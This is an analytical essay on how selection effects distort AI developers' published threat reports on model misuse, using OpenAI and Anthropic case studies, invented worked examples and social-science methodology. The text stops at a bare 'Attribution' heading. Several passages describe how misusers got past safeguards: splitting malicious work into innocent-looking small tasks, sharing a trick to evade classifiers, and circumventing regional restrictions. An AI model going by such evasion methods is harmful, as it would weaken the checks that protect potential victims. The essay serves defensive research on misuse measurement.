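# Selection effects in published AI threat-intelligence case studies

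## How a misuse case reaches a published threat report

In a threat report, an AI developer publicly describes misuse of its models that it says it found and stopped. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish these reports. They consist mostly of case studies, each describing one operation or one group of linked accounts. An operation is a connected set of harmful activities by one actor or group, such as a scam, an intrusion into computer networks, or a covert propaganda effort.

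Outsiders cannot read other people's conversations with a chatbot, so these case studies are one of their few sources on what criminals and governments do with AI. They cover only the operations that a developer noticed, managed to investigate and decided to publish. If those operations differ systematically from unpublished ones, the case studies are subject to a selection effect, meaning that the way cases are selected distorts what readers learn about misuse.

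### Who publishes, and how often

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* dates the start of the company's public threat reporting to February 2024. Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claimed in the OpenAI post *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the company was the first AI research lab to publish such reports. Social media companies were already publishing similar reports, and some of the people who worked on them moved to AI companies. Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, was previously Meta's global lead of threat intelligence, according to his speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

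At first OpenAI mostly released collections of cases. In October 2024 it reported disrupting more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of that year (OpenAI, 2024). It released further collections every four months from February 2025 to February 2026. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025), the June 2025 edition, had ten cases, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026), the February 2026 edition, had seven.

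After that, the format of OpenAI's reports varied more. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covered only Chinese influence operations aimed at American arguments about AI, and OpenAI reissued one of its cases as a separate web page, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). In August OpenAI published a report on a single case, a scam network in the Cambodian city of Poipet, which TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered. Later that month it published another single-case report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Around October 1 OpenAI disclosed that more than 15,000 accounts had tried to distil its model, which means extracting the technology behind it, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). On October 8 it published a report on two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian,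 that hid behind front organisations and invented authors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises that report.

Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. It released threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The next report in that series, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026 and covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation.

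Google also issues threat reports, and OpenAI names it and Anthropic as peers in this work. It is harder to say which large developers publish none, since a company has no reason to announce that it doesn't. A company that publishes no report may still have its models misused. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, never sees most of what people do with it. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a Chinese propaganda effort that ran two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines, so the models' developers would have had no conversations to inspect or accounts to ban.

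### From use to publication

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes its investigators' work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. An actor has to be using Claude before Anthropic can detect them, and this earlier condition also affects which cases the reports leave out.

Many actors use several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that actors may switch models at different points in their work. The full February report gives an example. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone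 ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had gone elsewhere for the editing too, OpenAI might have known only about the refused request.

**Flagging.** Anthropic says it learns of suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources (publicly available information). Automated detection relies on classifiers, which label text or behaviour as likely misuse or not. When Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, it credited both automated safeguards and its own investigators, but did not give the share of each. Leads can also come from other companies. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", a probably Russian account that wrote articles about African politics, after a lead from Meta. An operation's detection probability is the chance that a developer notices it.

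Investigators need more than a flag to identify misuse, because much of what scammers and propagandists ask for is ordinary office work. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a grey zone of prompts that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. In a case OpenAI called "Silver Lining Playbook", the users of a few accounts drafted emails inviting American officials and analysts to paid consultations and asked for help installing face-swapping software. OpenAI concedes that some of the requests looked like plausible recruitment letters or legitimate software installation. It became suspicious because the users hid behind a fake corporate identity and took an interest in geopolitics, but it could not establish whether anyone had sent the emails. Investigators also look outside the chat logs when they can. In "Fish Food", a case with links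 to the Russian network Rybar, one prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account.

**Attribution.** This is a judgement about who is behind an operation, and it can stop anywhere between a broad region and a named organisation. Anthropic attempts it "where the evidence allows". For "Silver Lining Playbook" OpenAI got as far as a likely origin in China. Its grounds were that the users wrote in Simplified Chinese, though their supposed company was in Hong Kong, where people typically write Traditional characters, and that they kept mainland business hours. For the Poipet scam network OpenAI graded its confidence by place: "very likely" Cambodia, "likely" in or around the city. Anthropic goes further with an actor that it labels GTG-20006, whose identification it calls consistent with public reporting that points to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian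 state hacking group. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal label for actors that abuse AI.)

**Disruption.** The developer bans the accounts. Anthropic then uses what it has learned to update its classifiers, policies and product safeguards, which changes what it is likely to catch next time. The actor may well return. OpenAI's October 2025 report includes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban.

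**Selection and clearance.** A developer can finish all this work and publish nothing. On its page, Anthropic promises to share its findings with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public "when relevant", but it does not say how it judges relevance. The company chose the cases it considered most notable and novel for its September 2026 report, and critics suspect that publicity also influences such choices. The developer must also decide how much of each case to publish. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the names of the working scientists in its biology cases and said it could not assert that they meant harm. In a hacking case, the developer also decides whether to publish indicators of compromise, which are web addresses, file fingerprints and other technical traces that let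 outsiders check whether the same actor has attacked them. An operation's publication probability is the chance that it appears in a public report once the developer has detected it.

### One case: "False Witness"

OpenAI's February 2026 report includes about three pages on a recovery scam, a fraud that targets people trying to recover money they lost to earlier fraud. OpenAI named the operation "False Witness".

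The scammers used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms, some of which then appeared in social media posts and online ads. They generated false attorney registration records, bar association membership cards, and confidentiality agreements meant to keep victims from asking anyone else for help. Most often, they asked it to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer. They promised victims that they would pay nothing until their money had been recovered in full, but then demanded a 15% "service fee", deposits and consultation charges. OpenAI does not discuss whether the group also used other companies' models.

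OpenAI also does not say how it first noticed the accounts. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings about the scam, so an investigator could have started from those. A classifier could also have flagged the forged bar cards, or another company could have alerted OpenAI. Each route would tend to find a different kind of scam.

OpenAI's staff looked for the law firms' state bar licences and found no evidence of any. They also found mismatched web domains and street addresses that did not appear to exist. They traced the invented lawyers across several websites, where the profile pictures appeared to be taken from social media or made with AI. One site posed as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scammers' messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

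OpenAI attributes the activity only to a country, judging that it "very likely originated in Cambodia". It adds that this fits public reporting on Chinese-led scam operations there, but does not give its evidence for the location. It does give some for "Date Bait", a romance scam in the same report, in which a few users told ChatGPT that they worked as scammers in Cambodia, one of them while asking for tax advice. OpenAI then banned "a cluster" of accounts, but does not say how many, when it banned them or how long the group had been active.

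There is almost no information about the last stage, choosing which cases to publish. In one report, OpenAI says it has taken down many scam operations from different parts of the world since it began reporting on them. The report includes full case studies of two, but OpenAI does not explain why it chose them.

### Three questions that readers run together

Readers of "False Witness" could easily come away believing three separate claims, and the case study is much better evidence for some parts of them than for others. The claims are that such scams are common, that they are advanced, and that AI made them so.

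Prevalence is how common misuse is in a stated population, such as the share of accounts or conversations in a given period, so measuring it requires a denominator. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. That is only a count, because it includes neither the number of users nor the number of networks OpenAI missed. A count of cases can also hide differences in scale. "No Bell" was one account and the distillation campaign of autumn 2026 involved more than 15,000, but each could be counted as a single case. OpenAI thinks that "Date Bait" was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, an estimate that relies on the scammers' own unverified messages. Even if accurate, that figure would show the size of one operation, not how common such scams are.

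Sophistication is the skill, planning and technical difficulty that an operation shows, whether or not AI supplied them. Robbie (2026), in *ChatGPT accounts posing as law firms and attorneys banned by OpenAI*, reported in the trade publication Lawyers Weekly that OpenAI had described the "False Witness" network as sophisticated. OpenAI's case study does not use the word. The planning could justify it, since maintaining six false firms and their staff takes organisation. The technical side was modest: websites, borrowed photographs, a messaging app and a translator.

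Uplift is how much more an actor achieved with AI than the same actor would have achieved without it. Anthropic defines it as the boost in capability, or the additional harm, that AI brings, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift is hard to measure because the version of the operation without AI never happened. Without ChatGPT, the "False Witness" group might have done nearly as well with a bilingual employee or an ordinary translation program, or it might have reached far fewer Americans. OpenAI offers no estimate. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about the hackers it investigated. It argues that a hacktivist with stolen access keys, some profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This claim concerns both sophistication and uplift, and the comparison with a year earlier is the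 investigators' estimate.

It also matters whether a case is compared with no AI at all or only with no access to one company's model. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead even after ChatGPT refused to plan it. But some of the memes OpenAI found under the campaign's hashtag carried an AI-generated label, and OpenAI does not think they were made with its models.

OpenAI grades the impact of influence operations on a six-point scale based on how far they spread, and readers can mistake a high grade for evidence that AI helped the operation a lot. In "Fish Food", the same prompt produced a tweet with more than 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers, and a tweet with 57 views, from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI attributed the difference to the accounts' existing audiences. It gave the Russian operation in the October 2026 report a Category 5, the highest grade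 it had given any operation it had disrupted. The operators ran a think tank in Latin America whose local employees, according to OpenAI's evidence, did not know they were working for Russians. Bot Mutiny reports that the operators mostly asked ChatGPT for help writing internal reports to a superior.

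## What a selected sample can and cannot show

Each stage between misuse and publication removes some cases. For any one type of operation, the combined effect is a multiplication:

expected published cases = number of operations × detection probability × publication probability

The operations are those that use one developer's models in a stated period. "Expected" means the average result if the same period were repeated many times, so an actual report may have a few more or fewer cases. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an operation's overall chance of appearing in a report. Readers see the left-hand side of the equation, but they would need both probabilities to work out the number of operations.

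Heckman's *Selection Bias and Self-selection* (1990) traces this common statistical problem to any sampling rule other than simple random sampling. The rule may come from the people who compile the sample, the people in it, or both. Threat reports involve both, since developers choose what to investigate and publish, while operators choose which company's model to use and how hard to hide. Selection can also happen without anyone choosing. *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of King, Keohane and Verba's *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), mentions European art scholars who underestimated the sophistication of early African sculpture because much of it was made of wood, which rots, unlike stone.

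### A report with 39 cases

Suppose that 10,000 operations use a developer's models in one year, 9,500 of them routine and 500 advanced. (All the numbers here are invented.) The developer detects 20% of the routine operations but only 10% of the advanced ones, because advanced operators hide better. It publishes 40% of the advanced operations it detects but only 1% of the routine ones, because another ordinary romance scam would teach readers little.

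| Stage | Routine | Advanced | Advanced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Detected | 1,900 | 50 | 2.6% |
| Published | 19 | 20 | 51% |

Detection makes advanced operations look rarer than they are, but publication then makes them look far more common. A reader who treated the report as a representative sample of all misuse would overstate the advanced share about tenfold, while seeing only 20 of the 500 advanced operations. Critics could therefore be right that threat reports exaggerate how advanced misuse is, and investigators could also be right that the reports show a small fraction of the advanced cases.

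The mix of published cases depends on how likely each type of operation is to appear relative to the other. An advanced operation has a 4% chance of appearing in the report, 20 times the 0.2% chance for a routine one. There is actually one advanced operation for every 19 routine ones, so the report has 20 advanced cases for every 19 routine ones.

A longer report compiled in the same way would have the same slant. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example. UK Biobank, a health study, invited about 9 million people and recruited some 500,000. Of its participants, 11% smoked, compared with 19% of the general population. The large sample made the smoking rate among volunteers precise, but that rate was still a poor estimate for the country.

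### Two worlds that produce the same report

The developer would publish the same report if there were 5,000 advanced operations instead of 500 and it detected only 1% of them. It would still detect 50 advanced operations and publish 20. With the 9,500 routine operations unchanged, advanced operations would make up about 34% of all misuse instead of 5%.

Even careful readers could not tell which of these worlds they live in. The developer's staff could not tell from their case files either, because they would have 50 advanced cases in both. Any number of operations and any detection probability that multiply to 50 would fit equally well.

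The difficulty is that there are too many unknowns. King, Keohane and Verba illustrate this with a single observation that yields the equation 35 = 3a + 5b. Its solutions include a = 10 and b = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, and a = −10 and b = 13. They add that describing a case in more depth does not help when there are more unknowns than observations. A threat report could describe its 20 advanced cases in a hundred pages without narrowing the range between 500 and 5,000.

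The same problem affects trends. If a better classifier raised the developer's detection of the 500 advanced operations in the first world from 10% to 20%, the next report would contain 40 advanced cases, twice as many as before, and their share of the report would rise from 51% to 68%. The amount of misuse would not have changed, but the report would be the same as if advanced operations had doubled and detection had stayed at 10%.

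Such changes are quite likely, since Anthropic, for example, keeps updating its classifiers. The probability of publication can also change, because techniques stop being novel. If a developer gives novelty enough weight when choosing cases to publish, a type of misuse could disappear from its reports even as it spreads.

The timing of a report can also mislead. The political scientist Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, reexamined a study by Albert Hirschman that covered Chilean inflation up to 1961. Inflation was 33% in 1959, 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, and Hirschman argued that competing groups would in time learn that inflationary demands were futile. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no sign that anyone had learned this. She thought the policies of one conservative government better explained the dip. A developer that publishes because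 its investigators have just found something striking also ends the series at an unusual point. Anthropic's judgement that some hacking campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier may well be correct, but a few recent cases can't establish a trend.

### What one good case proves

Selection is a much smaller problem for a claim that something has happened. If OpenAI's evidence about "False Witness" is sound, scammers got ChatGPT to help them pose as American lawyers, regardless of how investigators found them. One such case is enough to refute the claim that nobody does this.

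The evidence still has to support the exact claim. A case may prove that a hacker used Claude during a break-in without proving that the hacker needed it, which is a claim about uplift. Outsiders also have to rely on the developer's account unless the developer publishes indicators of compromise or the operation left public traces, such as websites.

Published cases also set a minimum count. In the invented example, there were at least 20 advanced operations in both worlds, provided the investigators identified each case correctly and the 20 are separate. If each identification has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is about 12%, and the expected number of genuine cases is 18. At almost any rate of such independent errors, it would still be very likely that at least one advanced operation took place. Adding up several companies' reports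 raises the minimum, but actors often use more than one company's model, so a reader may count the same group twice.

The number of published cases is a minimum, and the true number can be far higher. Published counts also cannot show which developer has more misuse. If one developer publishes 20 cases and a rival publishes five, the rival may have less misuse, weaker detection or a smaller writing staff.

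Geddes strongly criticizes drawing general conclusions from hand-picked cases, but still thinks such cases are ideal for "digging into the details of how phenomena come about". They suggest possible causes and reveal facts that don't fit existing theories. The "False Witness" case study is useful in this way, because a bank or police force can act on its description of the scammers' fee demands regardless of how many such groups exist.

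### What it means to find nothing

A developer may look for some type of misuse and find none. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the search was to find such misuse if it had occurred.

Suppose five operations of a given type exist and the developer has an independent 10% chance of detecting each one. It would most likely find none of them, since the chance of missing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the chance of detecting each operation were 50%, the developer would miss all five only about 3% of the time, and finding nothing would be good evidence that fewer than five existed.

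The 59% is the chance of finding nothing if five operations exist. People easily mistake it for the chance that five operations exist if the developer finds nothing, which also depends on what seemed likely beforehand. Someone who thought it equally likely that there were no operations and that there were five should lower the chance of five only modestly after an empty search, from 50% to about 37% (0.59 ÷ (1 + 0.59)).

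A related calculation gives the number of operations that could plausibly all escape notice. If each operation has a 10% chance of being detected, there would have to be at least 29 before the chance of missing them all fell below 5%. With a 1% chance of detection, there would have to be at least 299.

These figures assume that the developer misses each operation independently. Suppose instead that all five operators use the same trick to get round the safeguards. The developer's classifier either detects the trick or doesn't, so the developer catches all five or none. The chance of finding nothing then rises from 59% to 90%.

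Readers of published reports can infer less from a missing case than the developer can, because the developer may have detected the case but not published it. In the invented example, an advanced operation has a 4% chance of being both detected and published. With five such operations, the chance that none appears in the report is 0.96⁵, or about 82%. When people run open-weight models privately, the chance of detection is close to zero, so readers can infer nothing from the absence of cases about how often misuse happens.

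### Common traits and their causes

Readers of several case studies may mistake what the operations have in common for the cause of their success. Geddes gives an example of this mistake. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries grew so fast often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during their years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped economies grow.

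Geddes tested the theory that repressing labour helps economies grow. She scored countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, which were growing unusually fast, the results seemed to support the theory, with differences in repression accounting for 56% of the variation in growth. Among developing countries in general, they accounted for 7%, and greater repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. She does not claim to have disproved the theory, since some factor she left out might hide a real effect.

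If every advanced intrusion in a year of an AI developer's threat reports involved AI-written code, that would not show that AI made the intrusions advanced. The routine intrusions that the developer left out may also have involved AI-written code. The reports cover people who used the developer's AI, so they contain few comparable intrusions by people who worked without it. King, Keohane and Verba say that one can learn nothing about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it, unless one also considers cases that turned out differently.

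Scholars have often studied military deterrence by examining acute crises. But a crisis becomes acute only after deterrence has failed at an earlier stage, so these cases leave out the successes and can't be used to calculate a success rate. Threat reports similarly cannot show how often a chatbot's refusals work, because someone who asks for help with a scam and gives up after a refusal has done little that would fill a case study.

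The literature is less clear about whether selection makes a cause look stronger or weaker than it is. King, Keohane and Verba argue that choosing cases by their outcome makes causes look weaker, on average. In their example, each accounting course that a business student takes adds about $10,000 to the starting salary. Someone who studies only graduates earning at least $100,000 will estimate the gain at about $5,000, because graduates who took few courses enter the sample only if something else raised their pay.

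In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977), Heckman more cautiously finds that the direction of the bias cannot be determined in general without further assumptions about the unmeasured factors. His caution suits threat reports better because a developer's choices about which cases to publish may depend on sophistication, novelty, the quality of the evidence and the identity of the actor all at once, whereas the business student applied a single cut-off to a single outcome.

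Heckman also describes how a factor that affects only selection can look like a cause. Researchers observe wages only for women who have jobs. Having children affects whether a woman takes a job, so children may seem to affect wages in data on working women even if they have no such effect. Similarly, suppose that a developer publishes nearly every state-backed hacking operation it finds, however clumsy, but publishes criminal operations only when they are impressive. Criminals would look more skilled than state-backed hackers in its reports, even if the two groups were equally skilled.

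### False links among the operators a developer catches

Detection can also create a link between two unrelated traits. Munafò and colleagues explain the effect with two coins and a bell. Someone tosses both coins and rings the bell if either lands heads. The tosses are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees that one coin is tails knows the other is heads. The coins are therefore linked among the tosses that ring the bell. Statisticians call this collider bias, because two separate causes (the coins) meet in one effect (the bell).

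Berkson's bias is an older example, from hospital studies. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes how a study restricted to hospital patients can find that two risk factors tend not to occur together, although they are unrelated in the general population. Either factor can put a person in hospital, so a patient who lacks one is more likely to have the other.

For operators who misuse AI, the two traits might be lack of skill and carelessness. In an invented population of 4,000 operators, half lack skill and half are careless, with no correlation between the two traits. Either trait makes an operator easier to catch.

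| Operators | Number | Chance of detection | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and careful | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Skilled and careless | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Unskilled and careful | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Unskilled and careless | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

Half of the skilled operators and half of the unskilled ones are careless, but the developer catches few of those who are both skilled and careful. Of the 320 skilled operators it catches, 300 (94%) are careless, compared with 57% of the 700 unskilled operators it catches. An investigator who relied on these files would wrongly conclude that skill makes operators careless, perhaps through overconfidence, and might advise colleagues to wait for skilled operators to make mistakes.

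The false link between skill and carelessness depends on the pattern of detection. If carelessness multiplied everyone's chance of detection by the same factor, say ten, the files would still contain too many careless operators, but their share would be the same among skilled and unskilled operators. If skilled operators attempt bigger things and so attract more attention, the link could reverse, and the skilled operators in the files could look more careful than the unskilled ones. Outsiders do not know which pattern applies to any developer.

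Publication probably skews the sample further toward careless operators, because they leave better evidence. Operators who reveal less about themselves than the "Date Bait" scammers did are harder to identify and write about.

Munafò and colleagues tested how much selection is needed to produce false links. They simulated a population of 9 million in which a genetic score had no connection with a health outcome, then selected about 500,000 people, with selection depending partly on the outcome and partly on a trait tied to the score. With weak selection, few analyses produced a false link. With the strongest selection they tried and a moderate tie between score and trait, all 100 runs produced a statistically clear but false link. They also found signs of the effect in a study of British families. A genetic score for smoking had no association with whether mothers held a degree, but an association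 appeared in a smaller group that researchers had selected because enough DNA samples were available. These are medical samples, and nobody appears to have measured the effect among misusers of AI. But the same arithmetic applies, and selection in threat reports is likely to be much stronger.

### The information that would make an estimate possible

Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection. Heckman's method starts by estimating each case's probability of entering the sample. It turns that probability into a correction term, λ, which is close to zero for a case that was almost certain to be included and grows as inclusion becomes less likely. The average outcome among the selected cases is then

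Xβ + cλ

where X stands for the measured characteristics of a case, β for their true effects, and c for the strength of the tie between the unmeasured factors behind selection and those behind the outcome. If there is no such tie, c is zero and selection does no harm.

Suppose that sophistication follows a bell curve and that each operation has a 4% chance of publication. In Heckman's model, λ is then about 2.2. If the unmeasured factors affecting sophistication and publication have a correlation of 0.5, the average published case will be about 1.1 standard deviations more sophisticated than the average operation, or above roughly 86% of all operations.

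The method needs information about cases outside the sample. Heckman calls a sample censored if the available data allow an estimate of each case's chance of inclusion, and truncated if they do not. Published threat reports are a truncated sample for outsiders. The developer has records of the operations it detected but left out, so it could estimate the probability that a detected operation is published, though it knows no more than anyone else about the operations it missed. Heckman adds that the distinction disappears in practice if the chance of selection is known from some other source, so it is useful to ask where that knowledge could come from.

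Publication probability is the easier of the two to account for. A developer could publish the number of operations it detected, by type, beside its case studies. In the first example, readers would then see that there were 1,900 routine and 50 advanced detections, and the apparent share of advanced operations would drop from 51% to 2.6%, which is much closer to the true 5%.

It makes more sense for a developer to go on choosing notable cases, and publish the counts as well, than to choose cases at random. King, Keohane and Verba value random selection in large samples because it has no systematic connection with any trait of the cases, but they warn against it in small ones. If a researcher picks two cases at random from three with high, medium and low outcomes, two of the three possible pairs will leave out either the high or the low case. A random sample of 39 cases from the developer's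 1,950 detections would contain one advanced operation on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none. Such a sample would poorly serve defenders who want warning of new methods.

Detection probability is harder to estimate because it depends on operations the developer did not see. Staff could run realistic mock operations and count how many the usual process catches. If they ran 50 advanced ones and the developer's systems caught five, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 10%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. For a developer that had detected 50 real advanced operations, that implies a total of between about 230 and 1,500. This range is wide, but it would rule out the world with 5,000, provided that the mock operators hid as well as real ones do. Staff may not know the tricks real operators use to avoid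 detection, in which case the test would overstate the detection rate.

Other methods can account for misuse that detection missed. A developer can draw a random sample of all conversations and estimate the share that involves misuse, correcting for its classifier's mistakes. Researchers can compare two independently compiled lists of operations and use the overlap to estimate how many operations are on neither list.

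Even without numbers, a broader list may show the direction of the bias. King, Keohane and Verba consider a study of how involved American presidents are in foreign policy decisions. Records are available mainly for the less secret meetings, which are probably the ones where the president was less involved. They suggest listing every situation in which the president acted or spoke publicly, whether or not records of the meetings exist, and checking whether the documented cases underrepresent the use of force. For AI misuse, a comparable list might come from police files or victims' complaints. It would have gaps too, since many victims never complain, but those gaps would not depend on what an AI developer found interesting.

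To measure a trend, a developer would need to know only how its detection rate had changed, not the rate itself. It could run its current classifier on a sample of last year's conversations, if it still had them, and count the cases the old classifier had missed. In the example where improved detection doubled the number of advanced cases, this test would find about as many in last year's data as in this year's.

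## What the published case studies reveal about their own selection

Any inference from published cases to misuse in general has to start with what the developers disclose about how they chose the cases. OpenAI's reports of October 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 and Anthropic's of August 2025 and September 2026 contain about 70 case studies in total, and both companies say something about how they selected them. The cases themselves also provide evidence of selection, such as how investigators first noticed an operation, how much they learned about who ran it, and which details they left out.

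### What the developers say about their choices

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the company's investigators as a team that finds "deeply investigated sophisticated real world cases of misuse", so the team was looking for sophisticated cases from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic told readers that its cases, which it had picked because they were notable and novel, "aren't typical misuse".

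In its October 2025 report, OpenAI gives no general rule for how it selected cases. It describes one chapter, on users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, as a "limited snapshot" drawn from a selection of its disruptions. It adds that these users seemed to use ChatGPT as individuals, with no sign of large-scale adoption by their institutions.

OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two cases linked to the People's Republic of China (PRC). One has ties to a network on X that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Because the report covers only one topic, readers cannot use it to estimate what share of Chinese influence operations deal with AI.

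### The cases side by side

In the table, each case study counts as one case, and each AI company that Anthropic accuses of distillation counts separately. "Named actor" means that the developer linked the operators to a named organisation or a known group. "Country only" includes tentative judgements, but not cases where the developer identified only a language. The attribution columns leave out "Trolling Stone", one of the February 2026 influence operations.

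| Report | Cases | Types of harm | How first noticed, where stated | Named actor | Country only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 10 | 5 hacking or malware, 5 fraud | 6 cases: searches by investigators (2), outside leads (2), automatic bans (1), automated analysis of conversations (1) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 7 | 3 hacking or malware, 2 influence, 1 scams, 1 state surveillance and research | None | 1 | 4 | 2 |
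| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 4 influence, 2 scams, 1 suspicious approach to American officials | At least 1 case: outside lead | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 2 influence | None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 44 | 10 surveillance, 9 influence, 7 distillation, 6 hacking, 6 weapons, 5 biology, 1 scam | 14 cases: internal investigations (9), internal detections (2), outside leads (2), classifier (1) | 18 | 18 | 8 |

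Some of these judgements are close. One Chinese researcher, for example, counts as a named actor because Anthropic found links to the Academy of Military Sciences, but it did not say the researcher worked there. Reclassifying a few such cases would not change the overall pattern.

The number of cases depends heavily on how a developer divides its material. OpenAI's single October chapter on scams covers networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and its chapter on China covers at least five users. Anthropic treats three Iranian propaganda bodies as one case. Anthropic's total rose from 10 cases to 44 in just over a year, but this is poor evidence that misuse grew, because the later report also covers five kinds of harm that the August 2025 report did not: influence, surveillance, weapons, biology and distillation.

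### Detection

Published case studies leave out every operation that gave investigators nothing to notice. The developers say how they first noticed at least 21 of the 70 cases, and five of those began with a lead from outside. Anthropic learned from public reporting and partners that North Korean workers were using Claude to hold remote jobs. It learned of a chatbot for romance scammers from an independent researcher, of a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic from the campaign group All Eyes on Wagner, and of a political operation in Kenya from OpenAI. Meta gave OpenAI its lead on "No Bell".

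The share of cases credited to tips, five out of 21, may overstate how much developers rely on them. A company has reason to thank an outsider publicly but less reason to describe its own methods, because doing so would help the people it is trying to catch. Anthropic uses the phrase "internal investigations" for nine cases, which leaves it largely unclear what prompted those investigations.

Outside leads and some automatic checks are more likely to catch operators whom journalists, researchers or other companies already know. In October 2024, Anthropic's systems banned two of four new accounts before anyone had typed a prompt, and the users then abandoned the other two. The users had relied on internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported as North Korean. A new group with fresh addresses would probably have got further. Nobody used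 Claude in this case, so it shows that a hacking group wanted access but not what the group would have gained.

Investigators also encounter some scams by chance. A Cambodian scam network sent one of its text messages to an OpenAI investigator, as another network had done a few months earlier. OpenAI does not say whether either message started an investigation. If such messages do start investigations, investigators are more likely to find networks that text American numbers in bulk than ones that approach a few targets carefully.

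Several cases also fit the expectation that AI developers catch careless operators more easily. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's September report used VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. A Bangladeshi operator named a program "fake_news_3.py". Operators who divide their work into innocent-looking pieces are harder to catch. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small tasks. Anthropic also found a Russian procurement operation hard to identify because each request for a quote or a tender document looked mundane.

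Anthropic's location rules bias its sample in another way. It does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so users there break its terms before they ask for anything harmful, and disguising their location can attract attention. The actors in all five biology cases had got round such limits. In two of them, which involved venoms and toxins, the biology classifier let most of the work through, and Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A laboratory in a country where Claude is available could do identical work without breaking the regional rules or appearing in such a search. But the bias is only partial, since the September cases also include a French advertising agency, a technology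 company in Istanbul and a campaigner in Kenya.

The case of the ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement gives a rare view of activity that detection misses. The user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that covered far more than the campaign against Takaichi. According to OpenAI, the reports described "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. They also described dozens of tactics used against critics in China and abroad, including abusive complaints about dissidents' social media accounts, forged documents and impersonation of American officials.

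OpenAI learned of the operation through a single account, whose user wanted help with status reports. Those reports may be exaggerated, since officials have an incentive to impress their superiors. OpenAI searched public websites and social media and found activity consistent with some of the tactics, which supports the reports' description of methods more than their figures for staff and accounts. Even if those figures are several times too high, nearly all the work took place where OpenAI could not observe it.

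Other cases show the same gap. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted the engineering but left the surveillance in place. A group developing guided weapons in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. In such cases the AI developer sees one part of a project and may have only a rough idea of the rest.

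When an operation is detected also affects how successful it looks. Anthropic sees influence operations while people are still writing the material, whereas a social media company usually sees them after the posts have appeared. Anthropic concludes that these operations often fail to reach a genuine audience, but it stopped several of them before they could build one, so its own intervention explains some of the failure. In its cases, the operators who reached the most people fed text to established radio and television outlets, which already had audiences.

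### Attribution

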